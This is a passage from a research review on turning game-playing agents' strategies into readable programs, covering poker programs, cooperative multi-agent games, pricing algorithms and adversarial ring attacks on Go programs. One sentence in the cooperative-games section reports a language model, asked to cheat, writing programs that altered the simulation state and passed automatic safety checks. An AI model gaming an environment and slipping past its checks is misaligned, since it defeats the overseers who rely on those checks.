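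The worst result was always against CFR+, which plays the same strategy against everyone and doesn't look for mistakes. Hennes and colleagues call the loss of 4.4 chips an exploitability competitive with that of CFR+, but it is a worst case over only three opponents, none of which was trained to beat the programs. It is closer to a value loss against one strong, fixed opponent than to exploitability in the usual sense. The king-only rule for Kuhn poker shows how the two can differ, since it loses nothing to an equilibrium opponent but does badly against a best response.

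### Reading the best Leduc program

The best Leduc program has about 410 lines, but its strategy is much easier to summarise than the rock-paper-scissors one. It estimates its equity and how often the opponent folds, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. For a raise, it uses

value = P(fold) × pot + (1 − P(fold)) × (equity × larger pot − chips added)

This ignores the possibility that the opponent raises again. For example, if the program holds a jack at the start of a hand, the pot is 2 chips and a raise costs 2. The program assigns the jack an equity of 1/3. If the opponent calls, the pot grows to 6, so the raise is worth 6/3 − 2 = 0. If the opponent folds, the raise wins the 2 chips in the pot. The raise is therefore worth 2 × P(fold) overall, while checking is worth 2/3, so the program bluffs with the jack if its estimate of P(fold) is above 1/3.

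A reader can work out from the formula how the program will behave. Against an opponent who never folds, the formula favours a raise whenever equity is above 1/2. Hennes and colleagues write that the program then raises only with very strong hands, but the threshold in the code is much lower. Against an opponent who always folds, a raise wins the whole pot, so the program raises with any hand.

The code also suggests a way to exploit the program. The program starts with a count of one each for folding, calling and raising, and never discards old observations. A single fold raises its estimated probability of a fold to 2/4, which is enough for it to start bluffing with jacks. If an opponent folds 20 times in that situation and then switches to calling, the estimate falls back to a third only after 40 calls.

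The code also miscalculates equity. It lists the cards the opponent might hold in a structure that keeps only one entry per rank, so it treats a jack, a queen and a king as equally likely even when two jacks remain and only one queen. Suppose the program acts first with a king, both players checked in the first round, and the shared card is a queen. The remaining cards are two jacks, a queen and a king, so its equity is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. The program calculates 0.5, which is exactly the boundary between checking and raising against a player who never folds. This was the best program in the experiment, and its good results against three opponents didn't reveal the error, but a programmer could find it by reading the code and fix it in a line or two.

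Comments are less reliable. According to the comment at the top, the program reduces its strategy to a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code has no such parameter. The comment may be left over from an earlier version, since AlphaEvolve changes programs piece by piece. In a short conference version of the paper, Hennes and colleagues report finding "bravery" parameters in the generated code that adjust how aggressively a program bets. They may have meant a different program, but anyone who read only this one's comments would misunderstand how it works.

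### Measuring exploitability exactly

Leduc hold'em is small enough to compute a true best response, and Li and colleagues did this in September 2026 for players that use a search algorithm, which simulates many possible continuations before each move. A language model writes parts of this algorithm rather than a complete strategy. One part is meant for all games and decides which continuations to explore. The others are specific to a game and suggest promising actions, estimate how good a situation is, and guess the cards or dice that the player can't see.

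The general part worked well by itself against PUCT, the standard search method used for comparison. In Leduc hold'em, it was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than PUCT was with 1,000. In Kuhn poker, it needed only 50 simulations to beat PUCT with 1,000.

With the generated suggestions and estimates added, exploitability fell to 0.907 in Leduc hold'em and 0.475 in Liar's Dice, averaged over both seats. These were the lowest figures for any combination of parts, but they are still high. A Leduc player who folds to every bet loses one chip per hand to a best response, an exploitability of 1. In Liar's Dice, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an exploitability of 0.475 means that a best-responding opponent would win about 74% of games. Caen and colleagues showed that CFR gets much closer to zero in Leduc hold'em. Li and colleagues note that their system's search optimised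 only for results against other players, not for exploitability.

Adding the part that guesses hidden cards made the results worse, raising exploitability to 1.207 in Leduc hold'em and 0.570 in Liar's Dice. This part infers the opponent's cards from their actions, and a worst-case opponent can choose actions that make the inference wrong.

The printed CSRO program for Leduc has the same weakness. If the opponent raises in the first round, the program multiplies the weights of a jack, queen and king by 0.1, 0.7 and 2, which gives a 71% chance that the opponent holds a king and a chance of under 4% for a jack. These estimates may be accurate against ordinary players, but an opponent who has read the code can exploit them by raising with jacks.

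### LLM-PSRO and PolicyEvolve

CSRO extends LLM-PSRO, an earlier method that Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues described in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025). LLM-PSRO has the same outer loop but no refinement. The language model receives the full code of the whole mixture and writes several candidate programs. The candidate that does best against the mixture over 1,000 games joins the population. As the population grows, its code may no longer fit into the prompt, so CSRO can use summaries or a selection of opponents instead.

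Bachrach and colleagues tested the method on checkers with a small language model. They started with three programs, added one in each of five rounds, and repeated the process 20 times. By the end, the original programs were three of the eight but had only about a quarter of the probability in the equilibrium mixture. The new programs were therefore better on average than the old ones, but this doesn't show they were good at checkers. Bachrach and colleagues didn't test them against outside opponents, although strong checkers programs have existed for decades.

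*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops strategies by writing and testing programs, without solving for an equilibrium. It keeps a main pool of successful programs and a temporary pool of drafts. A language model writes a draft based on the three highest-rated programs, and the draft plays against opponents from the main pool. Another model call reads the match records, lists the draft's weaknesses and suggests changes. A draft joins the main pool once its win rate passes 60%.

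This threshold is an average, so a program that beats nine opponents and loses every match to a tenth would qualify easily. An equilibrium mixture would give the tenth program more weight, which would favor later programs that do better against it.

Lv and colleagues tested only one game, a wrestling match between two balls in a ring. After 20 rounds, the final program won every match against a random player and three programs that language models had written with simpler prompts. It was also longer than any of those three. Its rating within the pool rose steadily, but that rating measures progress against its own predecessors. The researchers did not compute a best response, even an approximate one.

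### Programs for groups of agents

In games where the players' interests partly coincide, a program can also organise who does what. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used language models to write programs for two such games. In *Gathering*, agents collect apples that grow back after a while, and can temporarily knock each other out. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. An agent that cleans loses one point, but the cleaning helps everyone.

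The same program controlled all ten agents, but it could give them different tasks because it received each agent's number. After each test, the language model received either the average reward alone or the average reward plus measures such as how equally rewards were spread and how late in the game agents were still collecting apples. It could revise the program three times.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the extra measures raised the average reward in Cleanup from 179 to 275 per agent but made almost no difference in Gathering (458 and 459). Gallego attributes this to the two ways a Cleanup program can fail. Apples stop growing if too few agents clean, and agents waste points and time if too many do. Both failures can produce the same low average, so the average doesn't show which way to correct the program. The extra measures do, because the apples run out early when there is too little cleaning,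 and the cleaners end up far poorer than the harvesters when there is too much.

One program written without the extra measures sets the river pollution levels at which four agents start cleaning: 15% for agent 0, 20% for agent 5, 40% for agent 1 and 45% for agent 6. The other six agents never clean. A program written with the extra measures assigns more cleaners as pollution rises and moves them to where they can remove the most waste.

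In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), Gallego gave a coding agent control over the prompts, the feedback and the supporting code. When its goal was to maximise the reward of the worst-off agent, it introduced a rota, usually based on

position = (agent number + ⌊step / T⌋) mod n

where n is the number of agents and T the length of a shift. Suppose ten agents work shifts of 100 steps, and those in positions 0, 1 and 2 clean. Agents 0, 1 and 2 take the first shift, agents 9, 0 and 1 the next, and over 1,000 steps each agent cleans for exactly 300. In Cleanup with Gemini, the programs from this process gave the worst-off agent 290 points, while total reward was only 1% lower than when the coding agent maximised the total.

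This rule is short and easy to read, but it isn't an equilibrium among selfish players. Gallego points out that a single program runs every agent, so none can deviate. If each agent chose its own program, one could skip its cleaning shifts and still eat the apples. The fair result comes from central control, and the experiments don't measure how much an agent would gain by leaving the rota.

Programs also need limits on what they can access. When Gallego asked a language model to cheat, it wrote programs that changed the state of the simulation instead of playing the game, and these programs passed the automatic safety checks.

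### Programs that read each other

Readable code also lets players base their decisions on each other's programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on *program equilibrium*, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other player's code before it acts.

This changes the prisoner's dilemma even if it is played only once. Suppose both players submit the program "stay silent if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise betray". Both stay silent and serve one year. A player who submits anything else is betrayed and serves at least three years, so neither player gains by switching to another program.

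The test for identical code is fragile, since an extra space makes two programs differ and both then betray. A more flexible program stays silent if it can prove that the other will too, but no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do. Lin and colleagues instead have a language model read the opponent's code and write a response, which it revises using the payoffs and any errors in test runs. They applied this to simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. A language model can recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing, but it may also rely on a comment that doesn't match the code.

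## Whether people can follow and use the rules

When researchers call a rule readable, they may mean that a person can predict what it will do, explain why it does that, or make better decisions with it. A rule can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print an example for the underpowered car that has to climb a hill. With x for the car's position and v for its velocity, the program calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

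- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, rolling left at v = −0.02. The scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can predict this, but the formulas don't show why it pushes left. The engine is too weak to climb the hill in one go, so the car has to gain speed by rocking back and forth. Near the bottom, the program therefore pushes roughly in the direction the car is moving. A person at the controls could follow that rule, but couldn't work out three formulas before every push.

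### Running time and size as stand-ins

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for ways to measure simulatability without them. They distinguish how hard it is to work out a single action, measured by the time a computer takes per decision, from how hard it is to read the whole policy, measured by its size in bytes.

The researchers started with existing neural-network policies for simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games, and copied them with DAGGER and related methods. The copies were linear formulas like the ones above, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and small neural networks. This produced roughly 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for the simple control tasks.

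Before being measured, each policy was rewritten as plain Python code that carries out one operation after another. This step proved essential because software libraries hide most of the work in the original versions, so policies of the same type had almost the same measurements even if one was many times larger than another.

Policies can rank differently on speed and size. Trees were faster than networks because a decision uses only one branch of the tree, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

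Kohler and colleagues also asked whether a simpler policy has to perform worse. In a spacecraft-landing task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small network offered the best compromise between simplicity and reward. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and only fairly simple policies solved the game. None of the copies solved the submarine game *Seaquest*, which has 180 inputs. On average, the copies nearly matched the original networks in the simple control tasks but did worse in the robot tasks and Atari games.

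Neither measure closely matches human effort. A processor multiplies two numbers almost as quickly as it compares them, whereas most people can see at once that 8,494 is less than 14,173 but need paper to multiply 30.830 by 0.02. The measures also ignore whether the inputs mean anything to a reader. Kohler and colleagues support the measures by pointing out that they agree with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, but didn't test their own policies on anyone.

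### Predicting what a tree will do

Qian and Zhao (2026) used human readers in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. Their method, which extends an earlier one called SILVER, estimates how much each input contributes to a policy's choices. It then finds situations on the boundary between two actions and fits a simple model to them. For the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, they built a decision tree from 36 of these boundary situations.

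Qian and Zhao gave thirty people trained in reinforcement learning the tree and four situations from the game, and asked them to work out which action the tree led to in each. They recorded the answers and response times, then asked the participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

One path through the tree looks like this:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283? If so, go left.
2. Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729? If so, go left.
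3. Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608? If so, take action 7.

The features come from a neural network that compresses the screen image into 16 numbers, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that these numbers have no clear meaning. A participant could therefore answer all four questions correctly by comparing numbers, without learning whether the character is chasing food or fleeing a ghost. Everyone also used the same tree, so the test can't show that this form is easier to follow than another. Qian and Zhao still conclude that their method substantially improves people's understanding of the player's behaviour.

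A follow-up by Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, reports the same task with 50 participants. It charts the answers, response times and trust ratings but doesn't state an overall accuracy. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree that supposedly goes with them starts with feature 13. The values would fit the tree from the earlier paper, so participants probably used that one. The printed tree is also cut down to three levels, while the reported game scores are for the full tree.

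Qian and colleagues also had a language model explain the new tree's decisions. It explained one move by saying that feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs, which only repeats the path through the tree. The same method gives a much more informative tree for landing a spacecraft, because the inputs are physical quantities. One path fires the main engine if the craft is sinking faster than a certain speed and isn't rotating too fast in one direction. A reader can see why that makes sense, and could also notice if the tree fired the engine at the wrong moment.

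### Checking whether a rule is safe

Following a rule through one situation is much easier than judging whether it works in all of them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested people on the harder task at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. They used *signal temporal logic*, a notation for what a robot must do and when. For instance, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Many researchers call such specifications readable, but Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

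Their own experiment had 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses such notations. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants saw a starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans, and chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plans that meet the specification lose.

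Each participant judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers. The opponents never moved, and the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols. Even so, participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants' errors were also mostly the dangerous kind, accepting a specification that allowed the blue team to lose. They were wrong about such specifications more often than right, though they usually recognised valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher on average, but their confidence didn't differ detectably between right and wrong answers.

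Siu and colleagues showed the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore did not fully explain the difficulty. Siu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which students learning another formal notation identified its symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

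People do better when they only have to check a single sequence of events. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether a sequence satisfied a formula. These participants were right more often than those in the capture-the-flag study, though they had more training and chose between only two answers. Both groups had more trouble when the correct answer was no.

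A different notation may make rules easier to follow. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), 25 people with scientific or technical backgrounds read instructions for a robot arm more accurately and quickly when the logic was arranged in levels. But the researchers excluded responses with low accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about readers who struggled.

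### Making better decisions with a flowchart

The best evidence that extracted rules can help people comes from a planning game. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020), people were asked to guide a monkey up a tree along one of six paths. Each path has three steps, each with a hidden reward or penalty. Players can reveal any of these values for $1, so they must decide which ones to check and when to stop.

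A computer can calculate the optimal policy, but it covers more than 16 million states of knowledge. Skirzyński and colleagues simplified it in five steps:

1. They recorded 64 of the optimal policy's decisions and grouped similar ones together.
2. A program searched for a short logical rule that described the decisions, using a vocabulary of 14,206 conditions.
3. If no such rule earned enough, the program dropped the group that was hardest to describe and tried again.
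4. The researchers translated the rule into a flowchart of plain questions. For example, the condition "among (not (is observed), has largest depth)" became a question about whether a spot was on the highest level among those not yet revealed.
5. They improved the wording after trying it out on people.

In the first version of the game, the largest rewards are at the top of the tree. Players following the flowchart check the top spots until they find a 48, the highest possible value, and then move. In the second version, the largest rewards are on the first level, and players check all of that level. In the third, rewards are equally large everywhere. Players explore the lower levels until they find a 10, check the two spots above it, and may then have to go back to the lower levels.

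Each experiment compared people who could see the flowchart with people who couldn't. "Agreement" is the share of a person's checks that matched the flowchart, with missing checks counted as mismatches. Scores are average points per round, based on what the player knew before moving. The figures for people are medians.

| | Large rewards at the top | Large rewards on the first level | Equal rewards |
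|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 157 | 146 | 119 |
| Agreement without the flowchart | 46.6% | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Agreement with the flowchart | 74.1% | 65.7% | 54.0% |
| Score without the flowchart | 33.25 | 22.85 | 4.00 |
| Score with the flowchart | 36.80 | 24.45 | 6.20 |
| Score if followed exactly | 39.17 | 28.47 | 7.03 |
| Score of the optimal policy | 39.97 | 30.14 | 9.33 |

The flowcharts significantly raised scores in the first and third versions. The increase in the second was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). In a fourth experiment, flowcharts improved decisions significantly more than feedback on people's own choices did.

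The table also separates the points lost by simplifying the optimal policy from those lost because people didn't follow the flowchart exactly. In the first version, simplification lost 0.80 points and imperfect use lost another 2.37. In the third, simplification lost 2.30 points and imperfect use another 0.83. Most researchers measure value loss on a computer, which captures only the loss from simplification. A rule that does slightly worse on a computer could therefore be the better choice if people make fewer mistakes with it.

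Agreement is mainly a measure of compliance, though Skirzyński and colleagues treat it as a measure of understanding. Participants with the flowchart could see it throughout the test and earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned a bonus for their score. This difference in pay probably increased agreement, but it also makes the flowchart group's higher scores more convincing, because that group wasn't paid directly for scoring well. The first three experiments didn't test whether participants could explain the strategy or use it after the flowchart was taken away.

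The most complicated flowchart also needed a lot of preparation. Participants practised answering its questions and took 51 minutes on average to complete the experiment, compared with about 10 minutes for the first experiment. The researchers excluded the 30 of 149 recruits who needed at least four attempts to pass a quiz, so the benefit may be smaller for people who find such instructions difficult.

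People can also learn from a computed strategy without being given a rule. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions involving the same concepts. With only four players and no comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice. The grandmasters also had years of experience that a beginner studying the same examples would lack.

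None of these experiments tested whether people can randomise well enough for games such as poker, where an opponent may know their rule. A player could bluff one time in three on average, as the rule requires, and still lose to an observant opponent if the bluffs follow a noticeable pattern.

### Language models as readers

Language models are much cheaper to test than people. Bashir and colleagues proposed rating programs by having a language model explain them, but Kohler and colleagues consider this too slow for large experiments.

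Speed is probably the smaller problem. A language model can read hundreds of lines of code in seconds and keep track of many numbers, so it could easily follow a program that no person could use, such as the rock-paper-scissors program with 32 predictors. As models improve, they will easily follow more programs that are no easier for people. A model may also recognise a standard task, like the car on the hill, from its training data and explain the usual solution rather than the code it was given.

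A model's explanation can also be wrong when its prediction is right, as in the poker test by Wang and colleagues.

To justify using models in place of people, researchers would have to give both the same rules and compare the kinds of mistakes they make, not just their average accuracy. In the capture-the-flag study, people tended to approve specifications that allowed a loss. If a model made just as many mistakes but mostly rejected valid specifications, testing with that model wouldn't reveal the errors people are likely to make.

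## Finding the cases where a rule fails

Reading a rule is an unreliable way to find its mistakes. In the capture-the-flag study, people misjudged specifications that allowed a loss more often than they judged them correctly. A more systematic search starts from where failures come from:

| Origin of the failure | Why ordinary test games miss it | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A rare situation with high stakes | It seldom comes up | Starting test games in that situation |
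| An off-path situation | It doesn't come up while everyone follows the equilibrium | Forcing a player to deviate |
| An opponent who adapts to the rule | The test opponents play fixed strategies | Computing or training a best response |
| A fault in the original strategy | The rule and the original agree | Testing both against the game itself |

Finding rare failures depends partly on the number of test games. If a rule fails in a fraction p of games, the probability of seeing no failures in n test games is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 test games, this is 8% if the rule fails in one game in 20, but 95% if it fails in one game in 1,000.

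Measures of fit don't help much if a mistake is serious enough, as in Bastani and colleagues' corridor example, where a single missed turn loses the whole prize. Researchers could use VIPER's training weights to decide where to start their test games. They should also check errors over the whole range of inputs, since a rule can have a small average error and still always fail in part of that range, as with the bids below the reserve price.

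### High prices and forced price cuts

Off-path behaviour has been a central issue in research on pricing algorithms. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simulated firms compete by setting prices over and over again. The firms used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much each action seems to be worth in each situation. Here, a situation s consists of the two prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. After charging price a and earning profit π, a firm updates one entry:

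new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new situation, α = 0.15 is the weight of new information, and δ = 0.95 discounts later profits. The firms chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often, reaching about 2% of the time after a million rounds. A session normally ended once both firms' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

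Across 1,000 sessions, average profits rose 85% of the way from the competitive level to the joint-monopoly level. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. In 64% of the sessions, both firms settled on constant prices. If both always charge 1.78, for example, a decision tree trained on those rounds has no branches and gives only the rule "charge 1.78". That rule matches the firm's strategy in every recorded round but covers only one of the 225 situations.

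This rule doesn't explain why neither firm undercuts the other. To find out, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, then let both continue with their learned strategies. If both had been charging 1.78, the other firm responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the discounted profits of the firm that made it by 3% to 4% on average. A better rule would be to charge a high price, respond to a price cut with a low price, and then gradually return to the high price.

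The details are harder to summarise because each pair of firms had its own usual prices and responses. Averaging the strategies from many sessions gave a nearly flat function with no recognisable pattern. It makes more sense to study each pair separately, by drawing an arrow from every combination of prices to the one that follows it. In one session that Calvano and colleagues drew this way, the firms took 6 rounds on average, and at most 18, to return to their usual prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) includes such graphs for markets with only four prices, which have just 16 combinations. In most of these markets, nearly every departure from the usual prices led to a price cut and then a return to those prices.

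Some learned strategies are short even including their off-path part. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), the algorithm learned to cooperate and to punish a deviation for exactly one round. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning firms charge the high price as long as everyone did so in the previous round, and otherwise switch permanently to the competitive price.

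### Whether the price cut is a punishment

Calvano and colleagues interpreted the response as a punishment that keeps prices high by making deviations unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of firms. They found the same fall and recovery in almost every pair, then stopped all learning and ran further tests:

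- They forced one firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other firm still cut its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average.
- They started the firms from each of the 225 combinations of prices. In 914 pairs, every starting point led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so the recovery after a price cut was nothing special.
- They matched firms with partners from other sessions. On a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13.
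- They matched firms with an opponent that charged a high price until someone undercut it, and the competitive price ever after. Within four rounds, 77% of the firms had undercut it.

The forced price rise isn't decisive, because firms following a rule could punish any departure from the agreed prices, including a rise, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge. The results with new partners are stronger evidence against the firms having learned a general rule for cooperating and punishing, because such a rule should have worked with other firms trained in the same way.

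Calvano and colleagues argued that the return to high prices was not purely mechanical. After a small forced cut, both firms charged even less than the forced price, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back. But a lookup table can send prices anywhere, so this is fairly weak evidence. They also found that the extra profit shrank from 85% to 16% when the firms gave future profits much less weight (δ = 0.35), as expected if the threat of later losses kept prices high. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports a fall and recovery in every run it kept, although in some runs the response was too weak to make the tested price cut unprofitable.

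### Opponents who work out the best reply

A single forced price cut tests only one deviation. To test all of them, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed an exact best response. If one firm follows a fixed rule, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and this one has only 225 situations, so a computer can solve its Bellman equation exactly.

The one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best plan increased a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both firms were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so undercutting could be profitable in nearly every pair even though the one-round cut usually was not.

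Calvano and colleagues had reported much smaller losses. They calculated that, at the prices that came up in normal play, both firms played best responses in about half of the sessions and the average loss was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this is because the earlier calculation covered only a single price change, followed by a return to the learned strategy. A longer plan can raise profit even if no single change does, because it can lead the other firm into situations where that firm has had hardly any training. Different training may also explain part of the gap. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4%.

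An exact best response puts an upper limit on what any opponent can gain against a fixed rule, if the model of the game is right. But the calculation grows quickly with the size of the game. The table for this market has about 50,000 entries with three firms and more than 750,000 with four. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, which is far too many for an exact calculation.

In games of that size, researchers instead search for weaknesses by training an attacker, as Timbers and colleagues did against AlphaZero, or by looking for situations that a player handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method of the second kind that involves no training and works with any type of player. Neither approach can prove that a player has no weaknesses.

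### The ring attack on Go programs

A rule with perfect fidelity repeats every mistake of the strategy it came from. In Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, the neural network and the tree copied from it both had perfect scores, but neither could reliably bring the pole to rest, because the score measured only whether the pole stayed up.

The best-known fault of this kind is in Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for how it would play in any position but had no access to its weights.

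The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and a ban on early passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the corrected program. This attacker exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it.

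This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. Even at ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of the time. The attacker itself lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

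These researchers attacked networks, not rules extracted from them, but a faithful copy of KataGo would presumably have the same weakness. DAGGER wouldn't remove it, because even if the copy's own games led to ring positions, KataGo, as the teacher, would supply the wrong moves for them. Comparing the copy with KataGo wouldn't reveal the weakness either, since both would make the same mistake.

A readable copy might make the fault easier to spot. KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group of stones is safe with a local calculation that breaks down for large groups. If a program contained such a step in plain code, a Go player could check how it handles a ring. But this explanation may be incomplete. The weakness was suspected to come from KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*,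 Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a strong Go program with another type of network, a transformer, and an attacker still beat it with rings in 78% of games.

### What a solver can prove about a tree

If a game is small enough, a program can try every case, as Shapiro did with his chess trees. That isn't possible if the inputs are continuous, like the position and speed of a ball. For such games, Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

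In their simplified Pong, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen, and the ball bounces off the other three sides. Five numbers describe a situation: the ball's position and speed in two directions, and the paddle's position. The proof works like this:

1. The tree divides all situations into regions with a single action each. The ball moves in straight lines, so after some further division, the next situation in every region is a linear function of the current one.
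2. The researchers write down these functions for 40 steps in a row, enough for even the slowest ball to travel down the screen and back up.
3. They add the condition that the ball starts in the upper half and fails to return there, and ask Z3 for a solution.

A solution is a *counterexample*, a starting position from which the player loses. If there is no solution, the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps. The same argument applies each time it returns, so the player never loses.

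The decision tree copied from the neural network had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a case where it could fail. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, so the copying introduced it. The network may have had other mistakes, but the researchers had no way to check.

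The table shows what they were able to establish for this tree and three others. Each check took less than five seconds.

| Tree | Property | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong, 31 nodes | The ball never gets past the paddle | False at first, proved after a repair | The ball needs a minimum vertical speed |
| Cart-pole, 3 nodes | The pole stays nearly upright | Proved | Only the first ten steps, with simplified physics |
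| Cart-pole, 3 nodes, with a formula at each leaf | The pole comes to rest | Proved for starting positions close to upright | Approximate physics, and a different teacher |
| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | Small changes in the inputs don't change the action | Holds for changes of up to 0.5 to 2.8 units | Checked in five situations |

The result for Atari Pong is much weaker than the one for the simplified game. Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of how the Atari game works, so they couldn't prove anything about winning or losing. A tree that consistently moves the paddle the wrong way can still pass the last test.

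Even this test was much slower to run on a neural network. For the same five situations, a specialised program took between 12 and 649 seconds on four and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The test also took longer on a larger tree: 36 to 40 seconds per situation for the 7,967-node tree from plain DAGGER, compared with less than 3 for VIPER's.

### Repairing a rule with counterexamples

A counterexample also shows where a rule needs fixing. In simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues saw that the tree was choosing a clearly bad action in the situation Z3 had found. They added a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in that region. When they reran the proof, Z3 found no further counterexamples. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem.

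Guo and colleagues automated this cycle for auctions of a single item. They wanted *strategy-proof* auctions, in which no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. This requires that a winner who raises their bid, while the others keep theirs, still wins. To test a network that picks the winner, they used integer programming to search for bids that break this condition. The search covers all possible bids, so if it finds none, the auction is strategy-proof. If it finds some, they train the network further with a penalty for those violations. If violations remain, a final step raises the price the winner has to meet until they would also win with any higher bid.

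The researchers tested the method on 65 distributions of bidders' values. In their main comparison, its revenue was on average 0.26% below an upper limit that may be impossible for any strategy-proof auction to reach. The best alternative, an earlier neural-network method that the researchers had made strategy-proof with their own techniques, was 2.7% below the limit. Often it was enough to train new networks from scratch until one passed the test. But for two distributions designed to be difficult, 100 attempts on each gave much lower revenue than the full method with counterexamples and repair. The exact test works only for tiny networks. It also applies only to the finished network, and the rule that the network imitates usually isn't strategy-proof.

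In Go, developers repaired a player without being able to prove anything about the result, and later attacks still beat it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it further until it won 47%. Tseng and colleagues tested versions with more of this training, and a new ring attack beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also found an unrelated attack on an earlier version, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

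Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker against the current program and then trained the program to beat it. The final program beat the attackers from all earlier rounds nearly every time. But they then trained a new attacker from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program. This attacker used yet another kind of ring and won 81% of games at 512 positions per move.

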